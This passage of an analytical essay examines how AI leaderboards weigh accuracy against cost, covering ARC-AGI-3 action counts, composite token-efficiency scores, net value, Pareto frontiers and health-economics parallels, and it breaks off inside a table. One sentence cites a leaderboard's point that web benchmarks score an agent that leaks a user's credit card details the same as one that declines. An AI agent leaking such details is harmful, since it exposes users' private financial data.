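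A scaffold can also contain knowledge of the games. While ARC Prize was preparing the benchmark, a Duke University research team wrote a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 that raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such scaffolds partly measure the skill of the people who wrote them. The provider adapter differs because its two features have nothing to do with games. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

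Newer models have the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard scaffold, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard scaffold with 81.2%.

### What a count of actions measures

A count of actions measures how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. ARC Prize distinguishes this from cost efficiency, and a system can do well on one and poorly on the other, as Astra did. With the adapter and max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average, but it cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one solved, or roughly $35 per solved game at the 42% success rate on the public games. The human cost is probably higher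 on the semi-private games, which are harder for people, but Astra still cost far more.

The cost of the testers is an imperfect comparison because it mostly pays for their time. ARC Prize also calculated the cost of the electricity a human brain would use, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game.

A low action count is worth pursuing when actions are slow, dangerous or hard to undo. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that an agent that acts less often is exposed to fewer hazards. This argument would apply to Li and colleagues' office agents, whose failed attempts could change a customer's record. In a computer game that can run at a thousand frames per second, actions take almost no time and carry almost no risk, so the count is useful only as a measure of learning.

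The ratio has already lost most of its ability to distinguish degrees of efficiency. Level scores are capped at 1.15, so an AI that uses half as many actions as the baseline scores the same as one that uses 7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve games with many more actions than people need, but found that frontier models mostly either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as humans do. If so, counting completed levels would rank these models in much the same way, and the ratio mainly separates them from brute-force search.

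An agent can also replace actions with computation, such as trying moves in its own simulation, which doesn't add to the step count. In another scaffold, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards. One program searched for routes and another predicted where the guards would move, and Astra checked the predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize warns that its human testers had no such tools, so these results describe the model and the tools together.

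Some researchers therefore report computation next to the score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* adds a token measure but gives no dollar figures, because its agents ran on a flat-rate subscription. ARC Prize instead fixes the hardware and running time in its competition for outside developers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. Frieder built that system for the benchmark, and the competition uses different games from the semi-private set, so the score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7% for $26,098. The action count alone would not show that the two runs used such different amounts of computing.

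## Composite scores and the value of a correct answer

A composite score combines accuracy and cost by a formula other than plain division. Most published composite scores come from research on reasoning models, whose developers want a score that rises when a model's answers get shorter without getting much worse. Because these formulas penalize or discount long answers instead of dividing by cost, a system can't get the best score just by making its cost tiny.

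### Four formulas

OckScore is the main metric of *OckBench*, a set of 200 mathematics, coding and science questions selected because models differ widely in how many tokens they use on them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Overthinking Score to compare 53 models on tasks such as adding and sorting numbers. Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy comes from *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), and the Accuracy Efficiency Score comes from *O1-Pruner* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Both papers present methods for training models to reason more briefly.

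In the table, *A* is accuracy, *T* is the average number of tokens per question, and "shortest" and "longest" are the lowest and highest values of *T* among the systems compared.

| Score | Formula | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| OckScore | *A* in percent − λ × log(*T*/*C* + 1) | λ = 10, *C* = 10,000 |
| Overthinking Score | 2 × *A* × *E* ÷ (*A* + *E*), where *E* = 1 − (*T* − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest) | None |
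| Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy | *A* × exp(−γ × (*T* − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)) | γ = 3 |
| Accuracy Efficiency Score | Share of tokens saved + 3 × relative gain in accuracy, or − 5 × relative loss | 1, 3 and 5 |

The Accuracy Efficiency Score measures both changes against a baseline model, which always scores zero.

OckScore uses the natural logarithm, according to the paper's appendix, and the choice of base affects the score. GPT-5.5 at medium effort got 86.0% of the questions right with 4,692 tokens, which gives the published score of 82.2. With a base-10 logarithm, the score would be 84.3.

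The next table applies the formulas to the four invented systems, with Medium as the baseline for the last column.

| System (invented) | OckScore | Overthinking Score | Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy | Accuracy Efficiency Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −2.44 |
| Small | 59.8 | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| Medium | 79.0 | **0.85** | **0.59** | **0** |
| Large | **85.1** | 0 | 0.05 | −8.55 |

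None of the formulas ranks Guesser first, so they improve on accuracy per token, which does. But three of them rank Guesser above Large, which answers 92% of the questions correctly. Large gets an Overthinking Score of zero because its answers are the longest, and it would still get zero if they were all correct.

When averaged over many questions, OckScore can also rank a model with short answers above one that is right more often. On a single question, a long correct answer scores higher than a short wrong one, as intended. But on the OckScore leaderboard, GPT-5.5 with no reasoning got 26.0% of the questions right using 260 tokens and scored 25.7, while MiniMax-M2.5 got 44.5% right using 57,346 tokens and scored 25.4.

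### The price in each formula

Any formula that trades accuracy against tokens implies how many tokens one more correct answer is worth. An extra token per question lowers OckScore by 10 ÷ (10,000 + *T*) points. One more correct answer per question would add 100 points, so it is worth 10 × (10,000 + *T*) tokens, or about 100,000 for a very brief system and 200,000 for Large.

The same calculation works for the other scores. In the Overthinking Score, a correct answer is worth (*E*/*A*)² times the gap between the longest and shortest averages. In Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy, it is worth that gap divided by γ × *A*. In the Accuracy Efficiency Score, a correct answer that the system gains is worth three times the baseline's tokens per correct answer, and one that it loses is worth five times.

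| Tokens a correct answer is worth | At Small | At Medium | At Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OckScore | 102,000 | 110,000 | 200,000 |
| Overthinking Score | 26,700 | 12,700 | 0 |
| Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy | 5,600 | 4,200 | 3,600 |
| Accuracy Efficiency Score, Medium as baseline | 3,750 or 6,250 | 3,750 or 6,250 | 3,750 or 6,250 |

At $40 per million tokens, an extra correct answer from Medium is worth between 15 cents and $4.40, depending on the formula. As a system gets wordier, the value of a correct answer rises under OckScore and falls under the Overthinking Score.

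None of these prices came from a user. *OckBench* chose λ = 10 partly by checking the resulting ranking against 22 prior beliefs, such as that a newer or larger model should beat an older or smaller one from the same family. Values of λ from about 2 to 6 fit these beliefs best, and a curve fitted through the leaderboard's best trade-offs gave about 20, so *OckBench* settled on a value in between. This is reasonable for a score meant to summarize expert opinion, but the score then can't serve as independent evidence that the opinion is right. *OckBench* calls λ an internal calibration and doesn't claim that it matches real prices.

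The team also reports that the ranking barely changes for λ between 5 and 15, which is true of the list as a whole, but first place does change. GPT-5.5 at medium effort leads when λ is 10, but on the published figures, xhigh effort leads when λ is below about 8.7, because its extra four points of accuracy then outweigh its longer answers.

*C* can also change the ranking. The paper's claim that it only sets the scale of the score holds when answers are much longer than *C*. With *C* at 1,000 instead of 10,000, Medium would beat Large by 73.1 to 68.0.

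Luo and colleagues set the default weights in the Accuracy Efficiency Score to 3 and 5, explaining only that a loss of accuracy should count for more than a gain. Later papers copied these weights. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) adopted them "as in previous work", and Peng and colleagues used them again in 2026. Weighting losses more heavily is sensible, but that reasoning would support 2 and 10 equally well.

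The score's first published results also contain an error. When Luo and colleagues told Marco-o1, a 7-billion-parameter model, to solve problems quickly, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.2% to 81.7% and its answers shrank from 530 tokens to 447. The formula gives −0.26, but their table shows 0.41, which is what you get by treating the lost accuracy as a gain with a weight of 3. Their own method gained accuracy on that test and scored 0.43, so its lead should have been much larger.

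The Overthinking Score has no adjustable weights, but its formula still determines how much accuracy counts relative to efficiency. Srivastava and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it penalizes imbalance. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency gets 0.18, while one with 60% on both gets 0.60. It isn't obvious why a user should want balance. Someone who needs correct answers and can afford the tokens would prefer the model with 90% accuracy.

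Another approach lets the weights vary by organization. In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) scored 39 organizations on how they spend tokens, using measures such as the reuse of stored input and the share of expensive models, but not accuracy. They saw no principled basis for fixed weights, so they gave each organization the weights most favorable to it. Seven of the 39 then got a perfect score, several with nearly all the weight on one measure. The paper therefore adds a version that compares each organization with random subsets of the others. This reduces the influence of outliers but still leaves open what the measures are worth.

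### Rank reversal

Two of the four scores rescale token counts using the shortest and longest averages among the systems compared, so adding a system can reverse the order of two others whose results haven't changed.

Suppose system A scores 70% using 1,000 tokens per question and system B scores 90% using 2,000. With γ = 1, Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy gives A its full 0.70 because A uses the fewest tokens, and gives B 0.90 × e⁻¹ = 0.33 because B uses the most. If a third system that uses 11,000 tokens is added, B is only a tenth of the way from the fewest tokens to the most, so its score rises to 0.90 × e⁻⁰·¹ = 0.81 and it ranks above A.

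| Comparison | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy, A and B only | **0.70** | 0.33 |
| Efficiency Adjusted Accuracy, with the third system | 0.70 | **0.81** |
| Overthinking Score, A and B only | **0.82** | 0 |
| Overthinking Score, with the third system | 0.82 | **0.90** |

The third system could put B ahead even if it got every question wrong. Anyone who wanted B to win could therefore add a very wordy model to the table.

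The same reversal can happen in published results. Bounhar and colleagues compared six models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 86.7% of the problems, averaged 17,888 tokens and scored 9.8. SmolLM3-3B solved 30.0%, averaged 13,136 tokens and scored 11.4. If the comparison had included a seventh model that averaged 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking would have scored 25.1 and SmolLM3-3B 17.3, putting the more accurate model ahead.

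Rescaling also exaggerates small differences in length when all the models give short answers. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified school word problems, one of Bounhar and colleagues' models gave the longest answers, at 2,124 tokens, and its accuracy of 89.24% became a score of 4.44. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking gave the shortest, at 1,373 tokens, and its score equaled its accuracy, 90.29%. A gap of about 750 tokens made the scores differ by a factor of 20, although the accuracies were nearly equal.

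The Accuracy Efficiency Score uses a fixed reference that someone has to choose. The table shows each invented system's score against three baselines.

| Baseline | Guesser | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −1.92 | **0** | −3.00 | −47.4 |
| Medium | −2.44 | −0.45 | **0** | −8.55 |
| Large | −2.64 | −0.76 | **0.25** | 0 |

Small ranks first when it is the baseline, and Medium ranks first when either of the other two models is. In this score, a correct answer is worth a multiple of the baseline's tokens per correct answer, so accuracy counts for less when that number is low. This does little harm when researchers shorten a model's outputs and compare it with the original, which is what the score was designed for, but it makes the score a poor way to rank unrelated models.

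OckScore doesn't have this problem because *C* is a fixed number, so adding a model leaves every other score alone.

### Stating the price

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) makes explicit how many extra tokens a gain in accuracy justifies. Its Token Economy Score divides the accuracy points that a reasoning model gains over a plain one by the factor by which its token use grows. The break-even score is 1, so a five-point gain justifies using five times as many tokens, but users can change this threshold.

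Even an explicit exchange rate between points and tokens can give inconsistent results if it measures token use in multiples. Suppose an upgrade's score is the points gained divided by the token multiple, and a score of at least 1 passes. Going from Small to Medium gains 20 points for five times the tokens, a score of 4. Going from Medium to Large gains 12 points for ten times the tokens, a score of 1.2. Both steps pass, but going straight from Small to Large gains 32 points for 50 times the tokens, which scores 0.64 and fails.

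Net value avoids this by putting both sides in the same unit. If a correct answer is worth *V* tokens, then:

net value per question = accuracy × *V* − tokens per question

| Value of a correct answer | At $40 per million tokens | Guesser | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $0.08 | 499 | **1,000** | 600 | −8,160 |
| 10,000 tokens | $0.40 | 2,499 | 5,800 | **7,000** | −800 |
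| 100,000 tokens | $4.00 | 24,999 | 59,800 | 79,000 | **82,000** |

Medium answers 20 more questions in every 100 correctly than Small but uses 800 more tokens per question, so it is the better choice when a correct answer is worth more than 800 ÷ 0.2 = 4,000 tokens. Large is better than Medium above 9,000 ÷ 0.12 = 75,000 tokens. Guesser is the best choice only when a correct answer is worth less than about 570 tokens. Accuracy per token ranked Guesser first because it implicitly valued a correct answer at only four tokens.

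Adding a fifth system can't change the order of these four, since each net value depends only on the system's own results and *V*. B is better than A if a correct answer is worth more than 5,000 tokens, whatever other systems are included.

Dividing the last row of the table by 1,000 gives 25.0, 59.8, 79.0 and 82.0. The first three match the systems' OckScores, and the fourth is three points below Large's OckScore. At these lengths, OckScore is therefore close to net value with a correct answer worth $4, but it penalizes long answers less.

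### Prices for errors, delay and abstention

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work out the same idea in dollars and add two further costs. They choose the system with the lowest average loss per question:

loss = cost of the tokens + price of latency × waiting time + price of error × share of wrong answers + price of abstention × share of questions declined

Each price is what the user would pay to avoid one error, one second of waiting or one refusal to answer. If the price of latency is zero and no system abstains, the rule ranks systems exactly as net value does when a correct answer is valued at the price of an error, because each error avoided is then a correct answer gained.

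Pricing abstentions separately from errors matters when a system can pass a question to a person. Suppose Medium, which gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong, declined to answer 15 of those 20. Its accuracy would still be 80%. But if an error costs $1 and a refusal 10 cents, its losses per 100 questions would fall from $20 to $6.50, excluding token costs. None of the four composite scores would reflect this improvement.

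The prices of errors and delays depend on the use. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs over $100, while a minute's delay costs perhaps $1. In a shop's search box, an error might cost $1, but even a tenth of a second's delay drives customers away.

They also show how to estimate the price of an error, using medical diagnosis as an example. A malpractice payout averages about $500,000, and two-thirds of suits follow an actual error. They assume one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or one in 1,500, which makes the average error cost $333. This is the cost to the doctor or the insurer, and it leaves out the harm to misdiagnosed patients who never sue, who are the majority. A patient choosing between two diagnostic systems would set a much higher price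 on an error.

The paper tests the method on three reasoning models and three others, using 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of contest problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. According to the abstract and conclusion, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01, but the results section and its chart put the threshold at $0.20. Both thresholds are low, since an error that makes a person spend five minutes redoing the task costs $0.20 even at a wage of $2.40 an hour.

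The chart averages the three models of each kind, but a buyer would pick the best one, so neither figure is the exact point at which a buyer should switch. The threshold also depends on the cost of waiting. When a minute's delay costs up to $5, reasoning models are generally the better choice only if an error costs more than about $10. When a minute costs $10, the threshold given in the results section is $100.

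They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if it is unsure. When delay was ignored, the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model for errors costing up to $10,000. On its own, Llama 3.1 405B was no better than a smaller Llama model, but it was good at recognizing its own mistakes.

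Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating serious work should usually buy the most capable model, because errors cost so much more than tokens. Their conclusion depends on the low cost per question in their study, which was between 1 and 10 cents even for the best reasoning models. The conclusion is less clear for agents. GPT-6 Astra cost about $315 per game on ARC-AGI-3, so a buyer has to weigh that price against the value of a solved game.

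### When users don't know their price

The obvious objection to net value is that it requires a number few users have. A manager may know that errors are bad without knowing whether one costs $2 or $20. This objection has some force, particularly when errors harm other people or vary widely in seriousness. Using a single price for errors also treats every question on a test as equally important, but tasks in real work rarely are.

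But users usually need only a rough range for the value of a correct answer. Medium is the best of the four systems if that value is anywhere between 4,000 and 75,000 tokens, or between 16 cents and $3. Zellinger and Thomson recommend a table showing the best system at many different prices, and they found that the same system is often best over a wide range of prices.

An evaluator can also publish the point at which the top-ranked system changes and let readers judge which side of it they are on. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) does this for four agents on tau2-bench, a test of simulated customer service, scoring each agent by its success rate minus λ times its cost in dollars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first at low values of λ, and o4-mini overtook it at 0.0514 per dollar. The reciprocal is about $19.50, so o4-mini is the better choice if a successful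 conversation is worth less than that, which an airline could probably judge for its own conversations. The figure is approximate because the differences in success rate between the four agents were too small for Huang to name a clear winner in any pair.

A hidden weight in a composite score can decide a close comparison without the reader noticing. *The Cost of Knowing* (2026) compared an agent designed to economize with a system that makes four attempts and keeps the best. The four-attempt system was slightly more factual, 0.9169 to 0.9103, but used nearly four times as many tokens. It scored lower on the paper's cost-weighted Q-Score, 0.5169 to 0.5217. It would have won with no weight on cost, so the ranking depends on the size of that weight. The paper reports 100 further trials to show that its gaps weren't noise, but those trials compared two versions of its own agent, not the agent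 with the four-attempt system.

A single number is most useful when somebody has to choose one system. A program that sends each question to one of several models needs a rule it can compute, and so does a firm that will sign a single contract. Showing score and cost separately leaves them with several candidates, because the Pareto frontier contains the best choice for every possible value of a correct answer. A buyer who picks Medium over Large is valuing a correct answer at less than 75,000 tokens, whether or not they have calculated it.

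The case for a composite score is weaker on public leaderboards, because their readers have different uses for a model and so value a correct answer differently. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), seven of eight computer science researchers asked for leaderboards to show cost, and the paper recommends detailed breakdowns over a single composite ranking. Huang also advises against folding cost into a single ranking without saying so. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in their survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* that most studies already report accuracy and efficiency separately, an approach they call simple and effective.

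OckBench reports accuracy, tokens and dollar cost alongside its score, so a reader who disagrees with λ can apply their own price. GPT-5.5 answered 172 of the 200 questions correctly for $28.20 at medium effort and 180 for $79.60 at xhigh, so the eight extra correct answers cost about $6.40 each. OckScore ranks medium effort first, but xhigh is the better choice for anyone who values a correct answer at $10.

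## Pareto frontiers

Evaluators can avoid putting a price on correct answers by keeping score and cost separate and discarding only the systems that no buyer should want.

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system in the comparison dominates. Medium, which scores 80% with 1,000 tokens per question, would dominate a system that scored 70% with 1,500, so it would be the better choice whatever a correct answer is worth.

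All four invented systems, including Guesser, are on the frontier because each one that scores higher also uses more tokens. The system that uses the fewest tokens is always on the frontier, however low its score, unless another system uses equally few and scores higher. A frontier therefore doesn't exclude degenerate systems. But it doesn't rank the systems on it, and a reader of the chart can see that Guesser scores 25%.

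*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots the factual quality of answers from models and research agents against the cost per query. Four systems are on the Pareto frontier, ranging from DR Tulu, the cheapest and lowest-scoring of the four, to OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the most expensive and highest-scoring.

### Incremental cost

Someone choosing from a frontier needs to know the incremental cost of each step up, which is the number of extra tokens divided by the number of extra correct answers.

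| Step | Extra tokens per question | Extra correct answers per 100 questions | Tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser to Small | 199 | 35 | 569 |
| Small to Medium | 800 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Medium to Large | 9,000 | 12 | 75,000 |

Large uses an average of 10,870 tokens per correct answer, about nine times as many as Medium. But switching from Medium to Large adds only 12 more correct answers per 100 questions, and each of these takes 75,000 additional tokens. A buyer should move to the next system on the frontier as long as each additional correct answer takes fewer tokens than it is worth. If a correct answer is worth 10,000 tokens, the buyer stops at Medium, which also has the highest net value.

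*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* includes a point with zero cost and zero accuracy in its charts, since anyone can choose not to use an agent. Accuracy per token corresponds to the step from that point to an agent, which the table leaves out. For Guesser, this step takes four tokens per correct answer. Ranking by accuracy per token amounts to taking the first step that uses the fewest tokens per correct answer and stopping there.

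### The same problem in medicine

Health economists met this problem decades earlier, when they compared treatments by cost per case found or per year of life gained. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, retell a well-known example from a 1975 paper by Neuhauser and Lewicki. Doctors would test for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer, up to six times as long as the results were negative. With six rounds, each cancer found cost $2,451 on average, but the sixth round cost $47 million per additional cancer found because the earlier rounds had left almost none to find.

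Brown and Burrows (1990) contested the $47 million figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*. The size of the effect depends on how good the test is. The sixth round finds a hundred-thousandth as many cancers as the first if every round catches 90% of those remaining, and a thirty-second as many if every round catches half. In both cases, the average cost per cancer found understates the last round's.

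Graves and colleagues also reworked an Australian study of 27 screening programs, which had compared each program only with existing practice. That study counted a program as worth paying for if a year of life cost less than about $65,449 in 2002 Australian dollars. The table shows the five programs Graves and colleagues kept, assuming that a cancer stays detectable and curable for ten years. A barium enema is an X-ray examination of the bowel.

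| Program | Cost (millions) | Years of life gained | Average cost per year of life | Incremental cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test every 2 years | $140 | 3,551 | $39,459 | $39,459 |
| Barium enema every 5 years | $248 | 6,023 | $41,194 | $43,687 |
| Barium enema every 3 years | $304 | 6,720 | $45,283 | $80,616 |
| Annual stool test, enema every 5 years | $370 | 7,076 | $52,315 | $185,054 |
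| Annual stool test, enema every 3 years | $423 | 7,299 | $57,923 | $235,859 |

All five programs are under the limit by average cost, but only two are by incremental cost. The original study also judged a colonoscopy every ten years to be cost-effective, at an average of $44,438 per year of life. On the same figures, a barium enema every five years costs $17 million less and gains 53 more years of life, so it dominates the colonoscopy program. Other Australian studies reached different conclusions about which test to use, so the example is better evidence about ratios than about screening.

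An incremental ratio does not show which option is better when one dominates the other. A system that scores one point higher than Medium with 400 fewer tokens has an incremental cost of −40,000 tokens per correct answer. A system that scores one point lower than Medium with 400 more tokens has the same incremental cost.

Health economists now often use net benefit instead, which is the value of the health gained minus the cost. It is the same calculation as the net value of an AI system. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* writes it for two options as:

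incremental net benefit = λ × (extra effect) − (extra cost)

λ is the value of one unit of effect. If a correct answer is worth 10,000 tokens, the better of the two systems in the last example gains 500 tokens per question over Medium and the worse one loses 500. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed the measure partly because confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios are inappropriate in many situations. Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, calls reporting incremental ratios unnecessary. That seems too strong for AI leaderboards, because a leaderboard can list the incremental cost of each step on the frontier without assuming a value of λ, and readers can compare each cost with their own λ.

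### Mixing two systems

A system can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice at every price. Suppose a fifth system scores 81% with 3,000 tokens per question. Nothing dominates it, since Medium scores lower and Large uses more tokens. But a user could send two questions in nine, picked at random, to Large and the rest to Medium:

average tokens = 7/9 × 1,000 + 2/9 × 10,000 = 3,000

average score = 7/9 × 80% + 2/9 × 92% = 82.7%

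The mix uses as many tokens as the fifth system and scores 1.7 points higher. Changing the share of questions sent to Large gives any point on the straight line between the two systems in the mix. The upper edge of the points such mixes can reach is the convex hull, which looks like a string stretched tight over the points on the chart. Guesser, Small, Medium and Large are on it, and the fifth system is below it.

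Health economists say that an option like the fifth system is subject to extended dominance. Comparing incremental costs shows this without a chart. Moving from Medium to the fifth system takes 200,000 tokens per extra correct answer, while moving from there to Large takes about 64,000. Anyone willing to use 200,000 tokens for an extra correct answer would also make the second move, so no one would choose to stop at the fifth system, however much they value a correct answer.

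How much this matters in practice depends on how far below the hull the systems are. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) compared ways of assigning models to the roles in a multi-step workflow. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 15 assignments were on the frontier, but only six were the best choice at some price. Those six covered more than 99.9% of the area under the frontier, so a user choosing by price would lose very little by ignoring the other nine.

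The random mix is also a natural baseline for routers, programs that send each question to one of several models. *RouterBench* (2024) calls it the Zero router and counts a router as significant only if it does better. A good router could do much better. If Large solves everything that Medium solves, a perfect router would send Large only the 12% of questions that Medium gets wrong and Large gets right. It would score 92% with an average of 2,080 tokens per question, while a random mix with the same average scores 81.4%.

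Real routers have captured little of the potential gain from routing. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. In tests that ignored cost, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect choice of model for each question.

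Mixing makes sense when the user cares only about totals over many questions, but it doesn't help when a limit applies to each question. If a service has to answer in the time that 3,000 tokens take, Large is always too slow and the fifth system is the best available. A user with a single question can't split it between two systems. They can only choose one at random, with a two-in-nine chance of paying for 10,000 tokens.

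Running two systems may also mean paying twice for setup, testing and security checks. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* mentions similar obstacles in health care, including fixed costs, equipment that hospitals can't buy in fractions, such as MRI machines, and equity. On equity, Graves and colleagues note that a blend of two programs gives some people the better one and leaves the rest with existing practice. Similarly, two customers with identical insurance claims could object if a random draw sent one claim to Medium and the other to Large. *Ethical Resource Allocation in Policing* distinguishes whether a program can technically be scaled down from whether doing so is ethical.

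Drawing a straight line between two points on a frontier also requires a score that can be averaged. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which tests agents in games, plots a frontier of cost against Elo, a rating based on wins and losses that was originally used for chess. An agent that tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to play like a 1,000-rated or a 1,400-rated player should beat a 1,400-rated opponent about 30% of the time, while a steady 1,200-rated player would do so about 24% of the time. The coin-tosser has no single rating, so a straight line between the 1,000-rated and 1,400-rated points would be wrong.

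### Simple baselines on HumanEval

A group at Princeton University made the case for frontiers in agent evaluation in 2024. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan reran three coding agents with claims to top scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, each with a few example tests. They did this first for *AI leaderboards are no longer useful* and then, with two colleagues, for *AI Agents That Matter*. The agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, ran the code they had written. If it failed the example tests, they debugged it, explored alternatives or wrote a reflection on the mistake before trying again.

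The group compared them with three much simpler strategies:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives average scores and costs over five runs for a selection of the 13 systems tested. Each system's position is based on the averages for all 13.

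| System | Score | Cost of all 164 problems | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 | On the hull |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | On the hull |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | On the frontier, below the hull |
| LDB (GPT-4, debugging by GPT-3.5) | 91.0% | $2.19 | On the frontier, below the hull |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 | On the hull |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 | Dominated |
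| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 | Dominated |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 | On the hull |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 | Dominated |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. LDB with GPT-4 is on the hull only because it scored a tenth of a point more than warming, or about one extra problem in six runs. Each extra problem cost roughly $24, compared with 16 cents for the step from escalation to warming. The five LDB runs varied by more than two points, so the tenth of a point is probably noise.

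The agent papers attributed their agents' scores to planning, reflection and debugging. According to the Princeton group, none had tested whether asking the model again would do as well. Some had also used weak baselines. The LDB paper reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, but the group got 89.6% by running the paper's own code. Without a proper baseline, most of what GPT-4 could already do seemed to come from the scaffold.

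Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEval favored the simple strategies. Its problems are few and easy, and models had probably seen them in training. GPT-4 solved nine in ten on the first attempt, so a scaffold could add little. The group left open whether elaborate methods help on harder work such as SWE-bench. On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold clearly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. The experiment is good evidence that agent papers needed cheaper baselines, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that reflection and planning don't work.

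The scores are now out of date, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. The group also proposed optimizing agents for score and cost together. On HotpotQA, its search for shorter prompts cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% with similar accuracy. The search itself cost $2.71, a one-time expense that a chart of running costs would not include. Members of the group later built *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which has a frontier for each of its benchmarks.

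### What a frontier depends on

A Pareto frontier only shortens the list of systems a buyer has to consider. The list may still be long, because systems that score higher usually cost more, and when one system scores higher and another costs less, neither dominates the other.

Frontier membership also depends on which systems the evaluator includes. Five of the Princeton group's other ten systems would have been on the hull without its three simple strategies, but only two are on it with them. Dominance is more stable than the composite scores that rescale costs, because whether one system dominates another depends only on those two systems. Incremental costs are less stable than dominance. Without Medium, the step up to Large starts from Small and takes about 30,600 tokens per extra correct answer instead of 75,000.

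Noise can also move a system on or off the frontier. Suppose Medium and the fifth system each answer a different random sample of 100 questions. Nearly half the time, the fifth system's measured score will be no higher than Medium's, and Medium will appear to dominate it. Resampling the questions shows how stable a frontier is. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of methods for shortening a model's reasoning, recomputed its frontiers 10,000 times. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the exact set of methods on the frontier often changed because nearby methods sometimes joined, but the two original members stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of the resamples. *ROM* (2026) reports each method's probability of being on the frontier, which is more informative than showing only which methods are on it.

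Most frontiers show only two measures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. On a frontier of score and cost, the agent that leaks the details could dominate the other if it were cheaper. Evaluators can add a third measure, such as harm or speed, but more systems will then be on the frontier. If 20 systems had unrelated scores, costs and speeds, an average of about 3.6 would be on a frontier of score and cost, and about 7.3 on a frontier of all three.

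A chart that shows each system as one point also hides the evaluator's choice of settings. Of GPT-6 Astra's six runs on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold, the max-effort run dominated the other five. With the provider adapter, the max-effort and high-effort runs were both on the frontier of Astra's own runs. If an evaluator had run Astra only at low effort in the standard scaffold, another model could have dominated that run but lost to Astra at max effort. A fair comparison requires a score curve for each model.

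## What leaderboards count as cost

To plot a Pareto frontier, an evaluator has to choose a unit of cost. Evaluators use output tokens, all tokens, dollars or hours, and the choice can change how the same systems rank. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, reports enough detail to compare these units. The table shows three of its agents. The times are totals for all attempts, and the other figures are averages per attempt.

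| Unit of cost | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 16,100 | 6,000 | 34,400 | Sol, Opus, Argon |
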